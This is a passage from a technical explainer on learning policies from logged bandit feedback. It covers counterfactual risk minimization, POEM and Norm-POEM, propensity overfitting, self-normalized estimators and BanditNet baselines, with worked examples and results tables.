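Maurer and Pontil also proved a guarantee for the policy that this rule selects. Its excess risk over any competitor fixed in advance is at most a term proportional to the competitor's standard deviation divided by √n, plus a term of order 1/n. If the logging policy is in Π, it can serve as the competitor. All its weights are 1, so clipping does not affect it and its standard deviation is at most 0.5. With a suitable λ, the policy CRM selects can then be worse than the existing system by at most an amount of order 1/√n plus M/n, leaving out capacity and constants. For plain IPS with the same cap, Hoeffding's inequality gives only M/√n. With a cap of 100 and 100,000 entries, M/√n is 0.32 and M/n is 0.001. The penalty makes learning safer mainly by making it much less likely that a new policy is selected by luck and then does worse than the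 old one.

The guarantee is weaker when CRM is compared with the best policy in the class. If that policy relies on actions that are rare in the log, its estimated risk has a large standard deviation, and clipping may add bias. CRM can then miss a real improvement because the log has too little evidence for it.

An example adapted from Maurer and Pontil shows both the benefit and the drawback of penalizing variance. One option always has a loss of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other has a loss of 0 or 1 at random, with an average of 0.55, and we observe it 100 times. If we choose the option with the lower observed average, we pick the random option, which is worse, 13% of the time. A variance penalty with λ = 2.5 lowers this to less than 0.1%. But if the random option's average loss is 0.45, it is the better option, and the penalty lowers our chance of picking it from 82% to about 7%.

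With logged data, the better options often have the larger variances, because improving on the logging policy often means taking actions that it rarely took, and those actions have the noisiest estimates. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge that their method does worse in this case, though they consider it "a somewhat unnatural situation". The penalty suits an operator for whom a bad change is worse than a missed improvement. It does the least harm when the logging policy has tried the good actions often, and Swaminathan and Joachims note that exploring the actions with favorable losses matters more than exploring widely.

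### Why losses run from -1 to 0

Adding a constant to every loss can change which policy is chosen when learning from logged data, though not in ordinary supervised learning, where it moves every classifier's score by the same amount. A policy that never takes any of the logged actions has a weight of 0 on every entry, so its estimated risk and variance are both 0, whatever the losses are. If losses run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), this policy gets the best possible risk estimate and no variance penalty. The search would then select policies about which the log contains no information.

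When losses run from -1 to 0, the same score of 0 is the worst possible. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale any loss that lies between a best value L and a worst value H:

scaled loss = (loss - H) / (H - L)

For example, a thumbs-down with a loss of 1 becomes 0, and a thumbs-up with a loss of 0 becomes -1. The rescaling also ensures that clipping can only make a policy look worse, which the proof of the bound requires.

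This choice amounts to assuming that every action missing from the log would have the worst possible loss. Swaminathan and Joachims call this very conservative and suggest that further assumptions about the losses could relax it. The assumption suits a system whose logged actions are mostly acceptable, since an unknown action is then a real risk. If most logged answers got a thumbs-down, an untried answer would probably do better than assumed.

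The scaling doesn't remove the problem entirely. London and Sandler (2018) point out in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that a policy can reduce variance by avoiding the logged actions as well as by staying close to the logging policy. A policy that avoids them completely has no variance, and its score stays at 0 for any λ, while a larger λ raises the scores of the others. In the ten-rating example, every mixture of A and B scores above 0 once λ exceeds about 4.6. If a third answer, C, were available but happened not to appear in the log, "always C" would then win. A penalty that is far too strong thus moves the learned policy away from the logged actions instead of back to the logging policy.

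### POEM

To apply the objective to a large class of policies, Swaminathan and Joachims wrote an algorithm called POEM, short for Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models. Its policies have the *softmax* form:

π_w(y|x) = exp(w · φ(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here φ(x,y) is a list of numerical features of the context and the action, w is a list of parameters of the same length, and Z(x) is the sum of exp(w · φ(x,y')) over all possible actions y', so the probabilities add up to 1. Actions with higher scores w · φ(x,y) get higher probabilities. Multiplying w by a large number concentrates the probability on the top-scoring action, so the ordinary linear classifier is a limiting case. The probabilities also change smoothly with w, as gradient descent requires.

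The sum Z(x) could be very slow to compute in multi-label classification, where an action is a whole set of labels for one item and 22 labels allow about 4.2 million sets. But if each label has its own weights, Z(x) is a product of 22 simple factors, one per label, and is quick to compute. POEM can therefore handle far more actions than methods like the Offset Tree, which treat every action separately.

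The square root of the variance is a second difficulty. Large-scale training normally uses *stochastic gradient descent*, which computes each parameter update from a small batch of examples. This works when the objective is a sum with one term per example. The standard deviation is not such a sum, because each entry's contribution depends on the mean over all the others.

POEM replaces the standard deviation with an upper bound that is a sum. Write uᵢ for the weighted loss of entry i, and ū₀ and V₀ for the mean and variance of these losses under the current parameters. A square root curves downwards, so it lies below any of its tangent lines:

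√V ≤ √V₀/2 + V/(2√V₀)

The variance V still contains the square of the mean, with a minus sign. The function -ū² also curves downwards, so a tangent line bounds it in the same way. Together the two steps give:

√V ≤ A · Σ uᵢ + B · Σ uᵢ² + C

with A = -ū₀ / ((n - 1)√V₀) and B = 1 / (2(n - 1)√V₀). C is another constant that depends only on the current parameters. The right-hand side equals √V at the current parameters and is never below it elsewhere, so any step that lowers the bounded objective enough also lowers the real one. This technique is known as *majorization-minimization*. POEM computes A and B in one pass over the log, runs stochastic gradient descent on the sums during the next pass, and then repeats the cycle.

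The resulting update shows what the penalty does to single entries. Compared with plain IPS, it multiplies the influence of entry i by

1 + λ√n · (uᵢ - ū₀) / ((n - 1)√V₀)

The penalty shrinks the influence of any entry whose weighted loss uᵢ is below the average ū₀. For "always B" in the ten-rating example, with λ = 1, each thumbs-up for B has about half its usual influence, which agrees with the worst-case reading of the penalty. Clipping has a similar but more abrupt effect. Once an entry's weight reaches M, making that action more likely no longer changes the entry's weighted loss, so the entry stops influencing the parameters.

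The objective can have several local minima, even with λ = 0. The variance term also needs an extra full pass over the data, which takes time. London and Sandler found POEM 25% slower than their own method on one dataset, and *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) still describes this pass as a barrier to large-scale use.

The clipping cap M and the penalty multiplier λ must still be chosen. If M is too small, every weight is clipped and all policies get the same estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting M to the ratio of the largest to the smallest logged propensity. In their experiments they used the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile, and they report that any reasonably large cap, such as 100, works well. For λ, they first find a value that keeps the logging policy's penalized score below 0, which rules out policies that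 avoid the logged actions. They then try this value and smaller ones, down to a millionth of it, and keep the one whose trained policy does best on a held-out quarter of the log.

The final choice of λ relies on the unclipped IPS estimate, which the penalty is meant to correct. Comparing only a handful of policies, on data not used to train them, reduces the risk. But if the held-out data contain few of the relevant actions, a penalty that is too weak can still score best by chance.

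### Turning labelled data into logs

Researchers can't tell from a real log how good a learned policy truly is, so they make artificial logs from fully labelled data, as Beygelzimer and Langford did when they tested the Offset Tree. They pick a logging policy, let it choose a label for each example, and record the choice, its probability and its loss. They give the learning algorithm only this record. They can then use the hidden labels to compute the exact loss of any policy on a separate test set.

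Swaminathan and Joachims did this with four multi-label datasets. Scene has 1,211 training examples and 6 possible labels, Yeast has 1,500 and 14, TMC has 21,519 and 22, and LYRL has 23,149 and 4. For each dataset, they trained a logging policy on 5% of the labelled examples. They then went through the training set four times, using this policy to draw a set of labels for each example and recording only how many labels were wrong. This count, the *Hamming loss*, includes both missing and extra labels.

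The procedure was repeated ten times with different random subsets. The table gives the average Hamming loss per test example. Both learning methods use the batch version, which processes the whole log at each step. The supervised model had all the correct labels, so its loss shows what a model could achieve with full information.

| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
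| Plain IPS with clipping | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Supervised model | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

On every dataset, POEM and plain IPS learned policies from the log that did much better than the logging policy that produced it. On TMC, POEM closed 55% of the gap between the logging policy and the supervised model, and plain IPS closed 28%.

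The gain from the variance penalty itself is less consistent. POEM's loss is 22% lower than plain IPS's on TMC, but only 3% lower on Yeast, 2% on Scene and 0.3% on LYRL. Swaminathan and Joachims found all four differences statistically significant, though even a small difference can be significant if it recurs in most of the ten runs. Faury and colleagues replicated the result with the original code and 20 runs, finding reductions of 21% on TMC and between 0.5% and 3% on the other datasets. Most of the evidence for a large benefit therefore comes from TMC alone.

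With stochastic gradients, the gap between the two methods was wider on Scene and LYRL but narrower on Yeast and TMC. On Scene, POEM's loss was 1.143, compared with 1.519 for plain IPS. But batch IPS reached 1.193 on the same objective, so most of that gap comes from the stochastic optimizer stopping at a poor solution, not from the missing penalty. Stochastic POEM was much faster than batch POEM, taking 276 seconds per run on TMC instead of 950, but its loss there was higher (2.522).

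In other tests on these datasets, more logged data improved POEM's policies, as the bound predicts. On Yeast, Swaminathan and Joachims trained the logging policy on 1% to 100% of the labelled data, and POEM always found a policy at least as good. It also improved on logging policies with much less randomness, though usually by a smaller margin. Always taking the learned policy's most probable action, instead of sampling one, lowered the loss further on three of the four datasets, for example from 4.517 to 4.065 on Yeast. In a small pilot at Bloomberg with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, POEM improved the estimated feedback while plain IPS made it worse.

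London and Sandler provided an independent test on image classification, with logging policies trained on 1,000 labelled images. The reward is the probability of choosing the right category:

| | Fashion-MNIST (10 categories) | CIFAR-100 (100 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| Plain IPS | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.334 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the variance penalty brought a modest but significant gain over plain IPS, which in these comparisons includes a standard penalty on large parameters. On CIFAR-100, POEM did worse than both plain IPS and the policy that produced the log. The variance penalty should make that outcome unlikely, but the guarantee assumes that the optimizer finds the lowest score in the class and that λ is as large as the theory requires. In practice, POEM started from a policy that chose uniformly among 100 categories, and clipped IPS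 estimates determined λ. The logs contained enough information for a better result, since a method that stays close to the logging policy's parameters reached 0.546 on them, even when it had to estimate those parameters from the logged choices.

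## Why can a policy win by fitting the log's accidents?

Overfitting usually means learning from noise in the outcomes. If three users happen to like a mediocre answer, a learner may conclude that the answer is good. A policy learned from logs can also overfit even when every recorded loss is exact, because its IPS estimate depends on which actions the logging policy happened to draw. The policy can get an excellent score by matching those draws or by avoiding them, almost regardless of the losses. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, named this *propensity overfitting* and called the usual kind *loss overfitting*.

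### Copying the log and avoiding it

Their example has k contexts and k actions, each numbered 1 to k. In context x, action x has a loss of -2 and every other action has a loss of -1. All contexts are equally common, and the logging policy picks actions uniformly, so every propensity is 1/k. The best policy picks the action with the same number as the context, and its risk is -2.

Suppose that k is 100 and that the log has ten entries, each from a different context. If a policy repeats the logged action in each of these ten contexts, every entry gets a weight of 100 and has a loss of -1 or lower, so the policy's estimated risk is -100 or lower. But the policy has only copied random actions. If it chooses just as arbitrarily in the other 90 contexts, its true risk is about -1.01, barely better than the worst possible risk of -1. The best policy has an estimated risk of 0 in 90% of such logs,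 because ten random actions rarely include a right one.

The error grows without limit as k increases, whereas in supervised learning an overfitted classifier can't look better than the lowest possible loss. More data reduce the error, but slowly. With 10,000 entries, or about 100 per context, a policy that takes the most frequently logged action in each context still has an estimated risk of about -4.2, while the best policy has about -2.

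Adding 2 to every loss instead rewards policies that avoid the logged actions. The right action now has a loss of 0 and the others have a loss of 1. In the log of ten entries, about 90% of all deterministic policies avoid every logged action. Their estimated risk is 0, now the lowest possible value, even though almost all of them pick the wrong action in nearly every context.

Scaling losses to between -1 and 0, as the CRM paper does, removes the reward for copying wrong actions in this example, because their loss is then 0. This works only because the example has two loss values. When most logged actions are partly right, as sets of labels often are, their losses are negative and copying them still lowers the estimate.

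### The mean weight

Both failures are visible in the *mean weight* of a policy on the log:

S(π) = (1/n) Σ π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ

If the logging policy covers every action, the expected value of S is 1 for any policy fixed in advance. In each context, the average weight is Σ π0(y|x) · π(y|x)/π0(y|x), which simplifies to Σ π(y|x) and equals 1 because probabilities add up to 1. But in the log of ten entries, S is 100 for the policy that copies the log and 0 for the policies that avoid the logged actions.

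The mean weight, S, also explains why adding a constant to the losses can change which policy has the lowest IPS estimate. If we add C to every loss, each policy's true risk changes by C, but its IPS estimate changes by C · S. Minimizing the estimate therefore favors policies with a large S when C is negative and a small S when C is positive.

We can calculate S from the propensities and the new policy's probabilities alone, so checking it requires no feedback. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, calculated S on 103 million ad impressions from the ad company Criteo. Each ad was a banner showing one to six products, which the logging policy drew at random with known probabilities. For a policy that fills banners uniformly at random, S was 0.98 on banners with one product but 0.37 on banners with five.

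The 99% confidence interval for the five-product figure was 0.26 to 0.49, which excludes the true expected value of 1. Some of these banners had propensities below one in a trillion. Very rare banners with enormous weights contribute much of the expected value, and a log usually contains too few of them. S is then too low, and a confidence interval calculated from the same log is too narrow.

Lefortier and colleagues therefore compared learning methods only on one-product banners, where S was between 1.00 and 1.01 for every learned policy. POEM's policy had an estimated click rate of 0.57%, compared with 0.54% for the logging policy and 0.48% for a regression method, although they had tuned POEM very little. A mean weight far from 1 is a clear sign that an estimate may be wrong, though a mean near 1 doesn't prove that it is right.

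### Dividing by the mean weight

Swaminathan and Joachims considered rejecting policies whose S is far from 1. They chose instead to build S into the estimate:

R̂_SN(π) = R̂(π) / S(π) = Σ wᵢδᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = π(yᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ

This is the *self-normalized estimate*, an old idea that survey samplers call the Hájek estimator. *Improved Regret in Adversarial MDPs via Model-Free Self-Normalized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes this connection and applies the estimate to learning in multi-step decision problems.

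The estimate multiplies each loss δᵢ by the share wᵢ/Σwⱼ. These shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the estimate is a weighted average of the observed losses and always lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

It also moves exactly with any constant added to the losses:

Σ wᵢ(δᵢ + C) / Σ wᵢ = Σ wᵢδᵢ / Σ wᵢ + C · Σ wᵢ / Σ wᵢ = R̂_SN(π) + C

Every policy's estimate changes by the same C, so their ranking doesn't change. In the k-by-k example, the policy that copies the log now gets an estimate between -2 and -1, and usually exactly -1. A policy that gives zero probability to every logged action has no estimate, because the formula gives 0/0.

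Here is the correction in the example of ten ratings, where A got four thumbs-up out of seven and B got three out of three:

| Policy | IPS reward | Mean weight S | Self-normalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.875 | 4/7 |
| Logging policy | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Always B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Dividing by S corrects for B being shown more often than expected, and the impossible reward of 1.5 becomes 1. With a single question, the self-normalized reward of a policy that always gives the same answer is that answer's average rating.

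### The price of normalizing

The self-normalized estimate is biased because the expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values. Suppose everyone likes B and nobody likes A, the logging policy shows B one time in five, and we want to evaluate a policy that shows each answer half the time. The new policy's true reward is 0.5. With only one log entry, the weight cancels and the estimate is that entry's reward, which averages 0.2, the logging policy's reward. The estimate averages 0.45 with ten entries and 0.495 with a hundred. *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (2017) describes the method as an interpolation between the plain average of the log and the IPS estimate.

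The bias is of order 1/n and the random error 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes the smaller of the two. With ten entries in this example, the root mean squared error is 0.22 for the self-normalized estimate and 0.32 for IPS. As the log grows, the IPS estimate approaches the true risk and S approaches 1, so their ratio, the self-normalized estimate, also approaches the true risk.

Normalizing does not always improve the estimate. In simulations in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), it reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others and slightly increased the error in a few. It can also fail badly when S is unreliable. For the uniformly random policy on Criteo's five-product banners, dividing by 0.37 raised the estimated click rate from 0.59% to 1.57%, above the logging policy's 1.26%. On one-product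 banners, where the estimates are much more reliable, the random policy did worse than the logging policy.

One remedy for rankings and banners is to normalize each position separately, as *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking* (London, Buchholz and colleagues) proposes. Each weight then depends on the probability of one item in one position instead of the tiny probability of a whole arrangement. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) points out that this assumes the reward at one position doesn't depend on the items at the others.

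Missing coverage causes a different error. When the logging policy never takes some of the actions that another policy would take, the expected value of S for that other policy is below 1. The self-normalized estimate then treats the missing actions as if they did as well as the policy's other actions. IPS with losses from -1 to 0 treats them as the worst possible, so normalizing makes the estimate less cautious. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes how a policy can improve its estimate by moving probability outside the range that the logging policy explored, which makes S smaller.

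The other drawback is that the estimate is not the simple sum over examples that stochastic gradient descent needs, because each entry's share depends on the weights of all the other entries. In *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) write its gradient as a sum over pairs of entries, in which each pair counts in proportion to the difference between its two rewards. If all logged actions earned the same reward, the gradient would be zero, so following it would not push the policy to copy them.

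### Lucky ratings still mislead

Normalizing doesn't correct for noise in the losses. In the ten-rating example, "always B" still has the highest estimate, still based on three ratings. If users liked B no more than A, with a 4/7 chance of a thumbs-up each time, all three ratings of B would be thumbs-up 19% of the time.

A variance penalty doesn't help in this case either. The usual approximation for the variance of the self-normalized estimate is

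V̂_SN(π) = Σ wᵢ²(δᵢ - R̂_SN(π))² / (Σ wᵢ)²

For "always B", only the three thumbs-up entries have any weight. Each has exactly the average loss, so the calculated variance is 0, and "always B" wins however heavy the penalty is. Under the original CRM objective, a λ above 1.31 was enough to select the logging policy instead. Much of the variance of the IPS estimate came from uncertainty about how often B would appear in the log. Normalizing removes that variance, which in this example was the only sign that B had appeared just three times.

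Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) proved in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that this weakness holds more generally. A policy gets the highest possible self-normalized reward if it gives some probability to at least one logged output with the top rating and none to any logged output with a lower rating. In the k-by-k example, such a policy could pick the right action in one context where the log contains it, and avoid the logged actions everywhere else. Its estimated risk would be -2, the best possible value. But if that right action appears only once in a log of 1,000 entries, the policy's S would be only 0.1, so S is still worth checking even when the estimator divides by it.

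Lawrence and colleagues point out that the estimate doesn't control where probability goes when it is taken from the other logged outputs, so it may go to outputs worse than the logged ones. They recommend stopping training early or adding a reward model, which also scores outputs that are absent from the log. They ran a test on translating German talks into English, with simulated ratings and randomized logs. The starting system scored 22.76 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Learning with self-normalized weights alone added 0.58 points, and adding a reward model raised the gain to 2.04 points.

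### Norm-POEM

Swaminathan and Joachims changed POEM to use the self-normalized estimate and the variance formula above, and called the result *Norm-POEM*. It keeps POEM's softmax policies, weight clipping and variance penalty. Each training step processes the whole log.

They repeated the POEM experiment on the same four datasets, this time with the same optimizer for all the learning methods. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test example over ten runs:

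| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
| POEM | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| Norm-POEM without variance penalty | 1.072 | 3.905 | 3.609 | 0.806 |
| Norm-POEM | 1.045 | 3.876 | 2.072 | 0.799 |
| Supervised model | 0.657 | 2.830 | 1.187 | 0.222 |

Norm-POEM did significantly better than POEM on all four datasets. Its loss was 13% to 14% lower on Scene, Yeast and LYRL and 4% lower on TMC. These gains are more consistent than those from the variance penalty in the original POEM experiments.

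To find out whether propensity overfitting was responsible, they measured S for the learned policies and trained each method again with losses shifted to be positive:

| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POEM's S, negative losses | 1.782 | 5.352 | 2.802 | 1.230 |
| POEM's S, positive losses | 0.274 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| POEM's wrong labels, positive losses | 2.059 | 5.441 | 17.305 | 2.399 |
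| Norm-POEM's wrong labels, positive losses | 1.058 | 3.881 | 2.079 | 0.799 |

With negative losses, POEM learned policies that copied the logged choices. On Yeast, S was above 5, when it should be close to 1. With positive losses, its policies avoided the logged choices, as in the k-by-k example. On TMC, this meant getting 17.3 of the 22 possible labels wrong, when tossing a coin for each label would get 11 wrong. The logging policy got only 3.4 wrong, so a policy that stayed as far as possible from its choices got most labels wrong. Norm-POEM performed almost the same whether the losses were negative or positive, and its S was always between 0.82 and 0.98.

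Norm-POEM was also faster, taking 228 seconds on TMC compared with 717 for POEM. POEM kept increasing its parameters to push the probability of every logged action with a negative loss towards 1. Norm-POEM's objective does not reward this, and it converged to much smaller parameters in fewer steps.

The variance penalty still helps, but the benefit again comes mostly from one dataset. On TMC, removing it raised the loss from 2.072 to 3.609, which is worse than the logging policy. On the other three datasets the penalty reduced the loss by less than 3%, and on Yeast the difference was not significant. Plain IPS with clipping reached a loss of 2.808 on TMC in the original POEM experiments, so normalizing without a variance penalty may have increased the loss there. The degenerate solutions that Lawrence and colleagues describe are one possible cause.

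### Guarantees and a close rival

The 2015 CRM bound doesn't apply directly to the self-normalized estimate, because its proof needs an average of independent terms. A common rule of thumb is to divide n by the mean squared weight to get an *effective sample size*. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) derives this rule from a bound on the mean squared error of the self-normalized estimate. The mean squared weight of "always B" is 0.2 × 5² = 5, so ten ratings give an effective sample size of 10 / 5 = 2, which is also the number of times we would expect B to be shown.

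Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, proved a lower bound on a policy's true reward that holds for logs of any size. For any t of at least 2, the following holds with probability at least 1 - 2e⁻ᵗ, as long as the right-hand side is positive:

true reward ≥ B · (self-normalized reward - ε) - √(t/2n)

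The factor B accounts for bias. It is 1 when the new policy equals the logging policy and falls as the two grow apart. The margin ε accounts for random error in the logged actions, and the last term for the random selection of contexts. We can calculate B and ε by drawing new actions from the logging policy in the logged contexts and recalculating the weights. Both depend only on the weights, so three identical ratings don't reduce ε to zero, although they do reduce the margin in the variance formula to zero.

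The proof assumes that exactly one action in each context has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. This fits classification but not ratings, because users may like several answers to the same question. The bound also covers only one policy at a time. It extends easily to a finite list of policies, but not to the infinite classes that POEM searches.

Kuzborskij and colleagues tested the bound by using it to choose among three policies: an ideal one, one trained with IPS and one trained with the self-normalized estimate. On simulated data with five actions, this method picked the best policy in all ten trials at each of three log sizes. On eight real datasets, it gave an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91 every time, while choosing by a doubly robust estimate without a bound gave between 0.21 and 0.91. The bound is conservative, and it never exceeded the true reward in 100 repetitions of another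 simulation.

Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, derived guarantees for the self-normalized estimate that can hold even when the weights have infinite variance. Their guarantees depend on how much of the new policy's probability falls on actions with large weights. The more there is, the more log entries it takes to estimate even the average weight accurately, as with Criteo's five-product banners.

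For evaluating policies, there is now a slightly better alternative to dividing by S. We can subtract a constant b from every loss, apply IPS and add b back:

R̂_b(π) = b + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(δᵢ - b) = R̂(π) + b · (1 - S(π))

This estimate corrects for a mean weight that differs from 1 and remains unbiased for any b fixed in advance. Jeunen and Gupta proved that, on large logs, the self-normalized estimate behaves like this one with b equal to the policy's true risk. Another value of b usually gives a lower variance, so the best constant does at least as well as self-normalizing once the log is large enough. We have to estimate the best constant from the log, which again adds a bias of order 1/n unless we use one part of the log to choose the constant and another to estimate the risk. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalization a stable and convenient default for very small logs.

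The measured differences are modest. On logs from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, Gupta and colleagues found an average relative error of 12.8% for IPS, 11.1% for the self-normalized estimate and 10.8% for IPS with the best constant subtracted. They also trained policies in a simulated recommender system, using the whole log for each step. Plain IPS ended with a clearly lower reward than either correction. The two corrections reached similar rewards, but subtracting the constant got there faster.

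## Does the method work with deep networks?

POEM and Norm-POEM score each action with a weighted sum of hand-designed features. A deep network learns its own features but has far more parameters. It trains on small random samples of the log, called *minibatches*, whereas Norm-POEM needs the whole log at each step.

In *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018) avoided this problem with a method called *BanditNet*. Given a large enough log, it trained an image classifier about as well as ordinary training on correct labels. However, each context in that test had exactly one right action, and the result may not carry over to feedback without this property.

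### Why a ratio can't be trained in small batches

The IPS estimate is an average over log entries, and so is its *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the estimate fastest. The gradient for one randomly drawn entry therefore equals the full gradient on average, which is all stochastic gradient descent requires.

The self-normalized estimate gives biased gradients when computed on minibatches. For a batch with a single entry, the weight cancels and the estimate equals δ, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the gradient is zero. Larger batches reduce the bias without removing it.

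Joachims and colleagues proved that no other function of a single entry, averaged over the log, can always give the gradient of the ratio. If one did, replacing an entry would change the gradient by the same amount whatever the other entries were. But the change does depend on the other entries. For example, in a log about a single question, a thumbs-up for A might be replaced with a thumbs-up for B. If all the other ratings are thumbs-up, every policy has an estimated reward of 1 before and after, so the gradient stays at zero. If all the others are thumbs-down, the gradient switches from favouring A to favouring B.

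### BanditNet

Suppose we knew S*, the mean weight of the policy with the best self-normalized estimate. All policies with this mean weight have the same denominator, so the best of them is simply the one with the lowest IPS estimate. We could then minimize a plain sum under the constraint that S(π) = S*. The usual tool for such a problem is the *Lagrangian*, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier b:

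L(π, b) = (1/n) Σ wᵢδᵢ - b · (S(π) - S*) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(δᵢ - b) + b · S*

The last term is the same for every policy, so for a fixed b, the best policy minimizes the IPS estimate with b subtracted from every loss. This estimate is a plain sum, so it works with minibatches.

BanditNet doesn't require the value of S*. It trains one network for each of several values of b, then calculates each network's mean weight and keeps the network with the lowest self-normalized estimate. Raising b makes every logged action look better, so the trained policy takes logged actions more often. Joachims and colleagues proved that S therefore rises with b, so searching over b also searches over S.

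Only values of S near 1 are worth trying when the log is large. If no propensity is below 0.05 and the log has 50,000 entries, the bound puts the mean weight of the truly best policy between 0.88 and 1.12 with 95% probability. The method's main drawback is that it needs a full training run for each value of b.

### The same constant in REINFORCE

Subtracting a constant from the feedback is an old technique in reinforcement learning. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, draws an action from the current policy, observes its reward r, and changes the parameters in the direction (r - b) · ∇log π(y|x), where the constant b is called the *baseline*. As Weaver and Tao explain in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2001), the baseline affects the variance of the gradient estimate but doesn't bias it. Its average contribution is b ·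 Σ ∇π(y|x), which is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel out.

On a fixed log, S varies from policy to policy, so the choice of b also affects which policy wins.

Gupta and colleagues showed that BanditNet's constant, a REINFORCE-style baseline and a doubly robust estimate whose reward model is a single number all produce the same gradient. They also derived the b that minimizes the gradient's variance:

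b = Σ ‖∇wᵢ‖² · δᵢ / Σ ‖∇wᵢ‖²

This is a weighted average of the losses, in which an entry counts for more if its importance weight is more sensitive to the parameters. It can be calculated from the log alone, which removes the need to search over b. In a simulated recommender system with batches of 1,024 entries, it led to considerably better policies than BanditNet. But the experiments used only linear models, and Joachims and colleagues had doubted that the variance of the gradient is the main problem when learning from a fixed log.

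### The CIFAR-10 test

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 photographs for training. Joachims and colleagues wrote a logging policy that chose the wrong category 49% of the time. For each photograph, the log recorded only the chosen category, its propensity, and a loss of 0 if the choice was right or 1 if wrong. They trained a ResNet, a common type of deep network for images, on this log with nine values of b from 0.65 to 1.05.

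The error rate on new photographs was 13% with the smallest log and fell to 8.2% as the log grew to about 250,000 entries, or five per training photograph. At that point the network was about as accurate as the same network trained on all the correct labels.

Values of b between 0.8 and 1.0 worked well, and the self-normalized estimate on the training log roughly identified this range. With b = 0, the network did worse than the logging policy. At that setting, an entry with the right label has zero loss and doesn't affect training, while an entry with a wrong label pushes the network away from that label without indicating which of the other nine is right.

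With b = 1, the loss is -1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, which is the scaling the original CRM paper recommends. Since b = 1 was in the good range, plain IPS also did well here with correctly scaled losses, and its failure at b = 0 was due to the scaling.

REINFORCE often uses the current policy's expected loss as its baseline, b. For the best networks this loss was between 0.08 and 0.13, far outside the range of baselines that worked well. Calculus nevertheless suggests such a value, because b equals the best policy's own self-normalized loss when the gradient of the ratio is zero. The likely problem is that a network this large can push its estimated loss on the log close to 0, and a b that small hardly rewards right labels. Even at b = 0.1, the pull towards a right label is only a ninth as strong as the push away from a wrong one, before weighting.

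Joachims and colleagues left out the variance penalty because CIFAR-10 has no separate validation set for tuning it. The test therefore supports using a constant with deep networks, but it provides no evidence about the variance penalty, which is the other half of CRM. They also suggested checking the mean weight, S. Its standard error was below 0.013 for every network, so they would distrust any network whose S fell outside 0.974 to 1.026.

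### When a network can fit every entry

Modern networks are often *overparameterized*, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. In supervised learning, they usually still do well on new examples. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that in learning from logs, this also holds for regression but not for policy search.

They traced the difference to what they call *bandit error*. This is the gap in true average reward between two policies trained on the same contexts, one with the rewards of all actions and the other with only the logged action's reward. It is separate from the reward lost because the policy class is too small, and from the reward lost because there are few contexts or the rewards are noisy.

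Suppose each question has two possible answers, where A always earns a reward of 1 and B always earns 2. The logging policy shows each answer half the time. Every question in the log is different, and the network can fit each one separately. In the IPS estimate, an entry for A contributes 2 · π(A|x) and an entry for B contributes 4 · π(B|x). The network maximizes each term by giving the logged answer a probability of 1, whether it is A or B. It therefore copies the log and earns 1.5 on average, the same as the logging policy, although always choosing B would earn 2.

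An objective is *action-stable* for a context if some prediction is optimal whichever action the log contains. Regression has this property because predicting 1 for A and 2 for B gives no error in either case. Policy search has it only if exactly one action still has a positive reward after we subtract the baseline. A baseline of 1.5 (b = -1.5 on the loss scale) achieves this here by changing the rewards to -0.5 and 0.5. Training then lowers the probability of A if the log contains A and raises the probability of B if it contains B, so the network learns to choose B in both cases.

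Now suppose this describes only half of the questions, and in the other half A earns 3 and B earns 4. The table shows what the network learns on the logged questions with different baselines. The best possible average reward is 3.

| Reward baseline | Rewards 1 and 2 | Rewards 3 and 4 | Mean weight S | Self-normalized reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the log | Copies the log | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
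| 1.5 | Picks B | Copies the log | 1.5 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 2.5 | Avoids logged answers | Copies the log | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | Avoids logged answers | Picks B | 0.5 | 4 | 2.75 |

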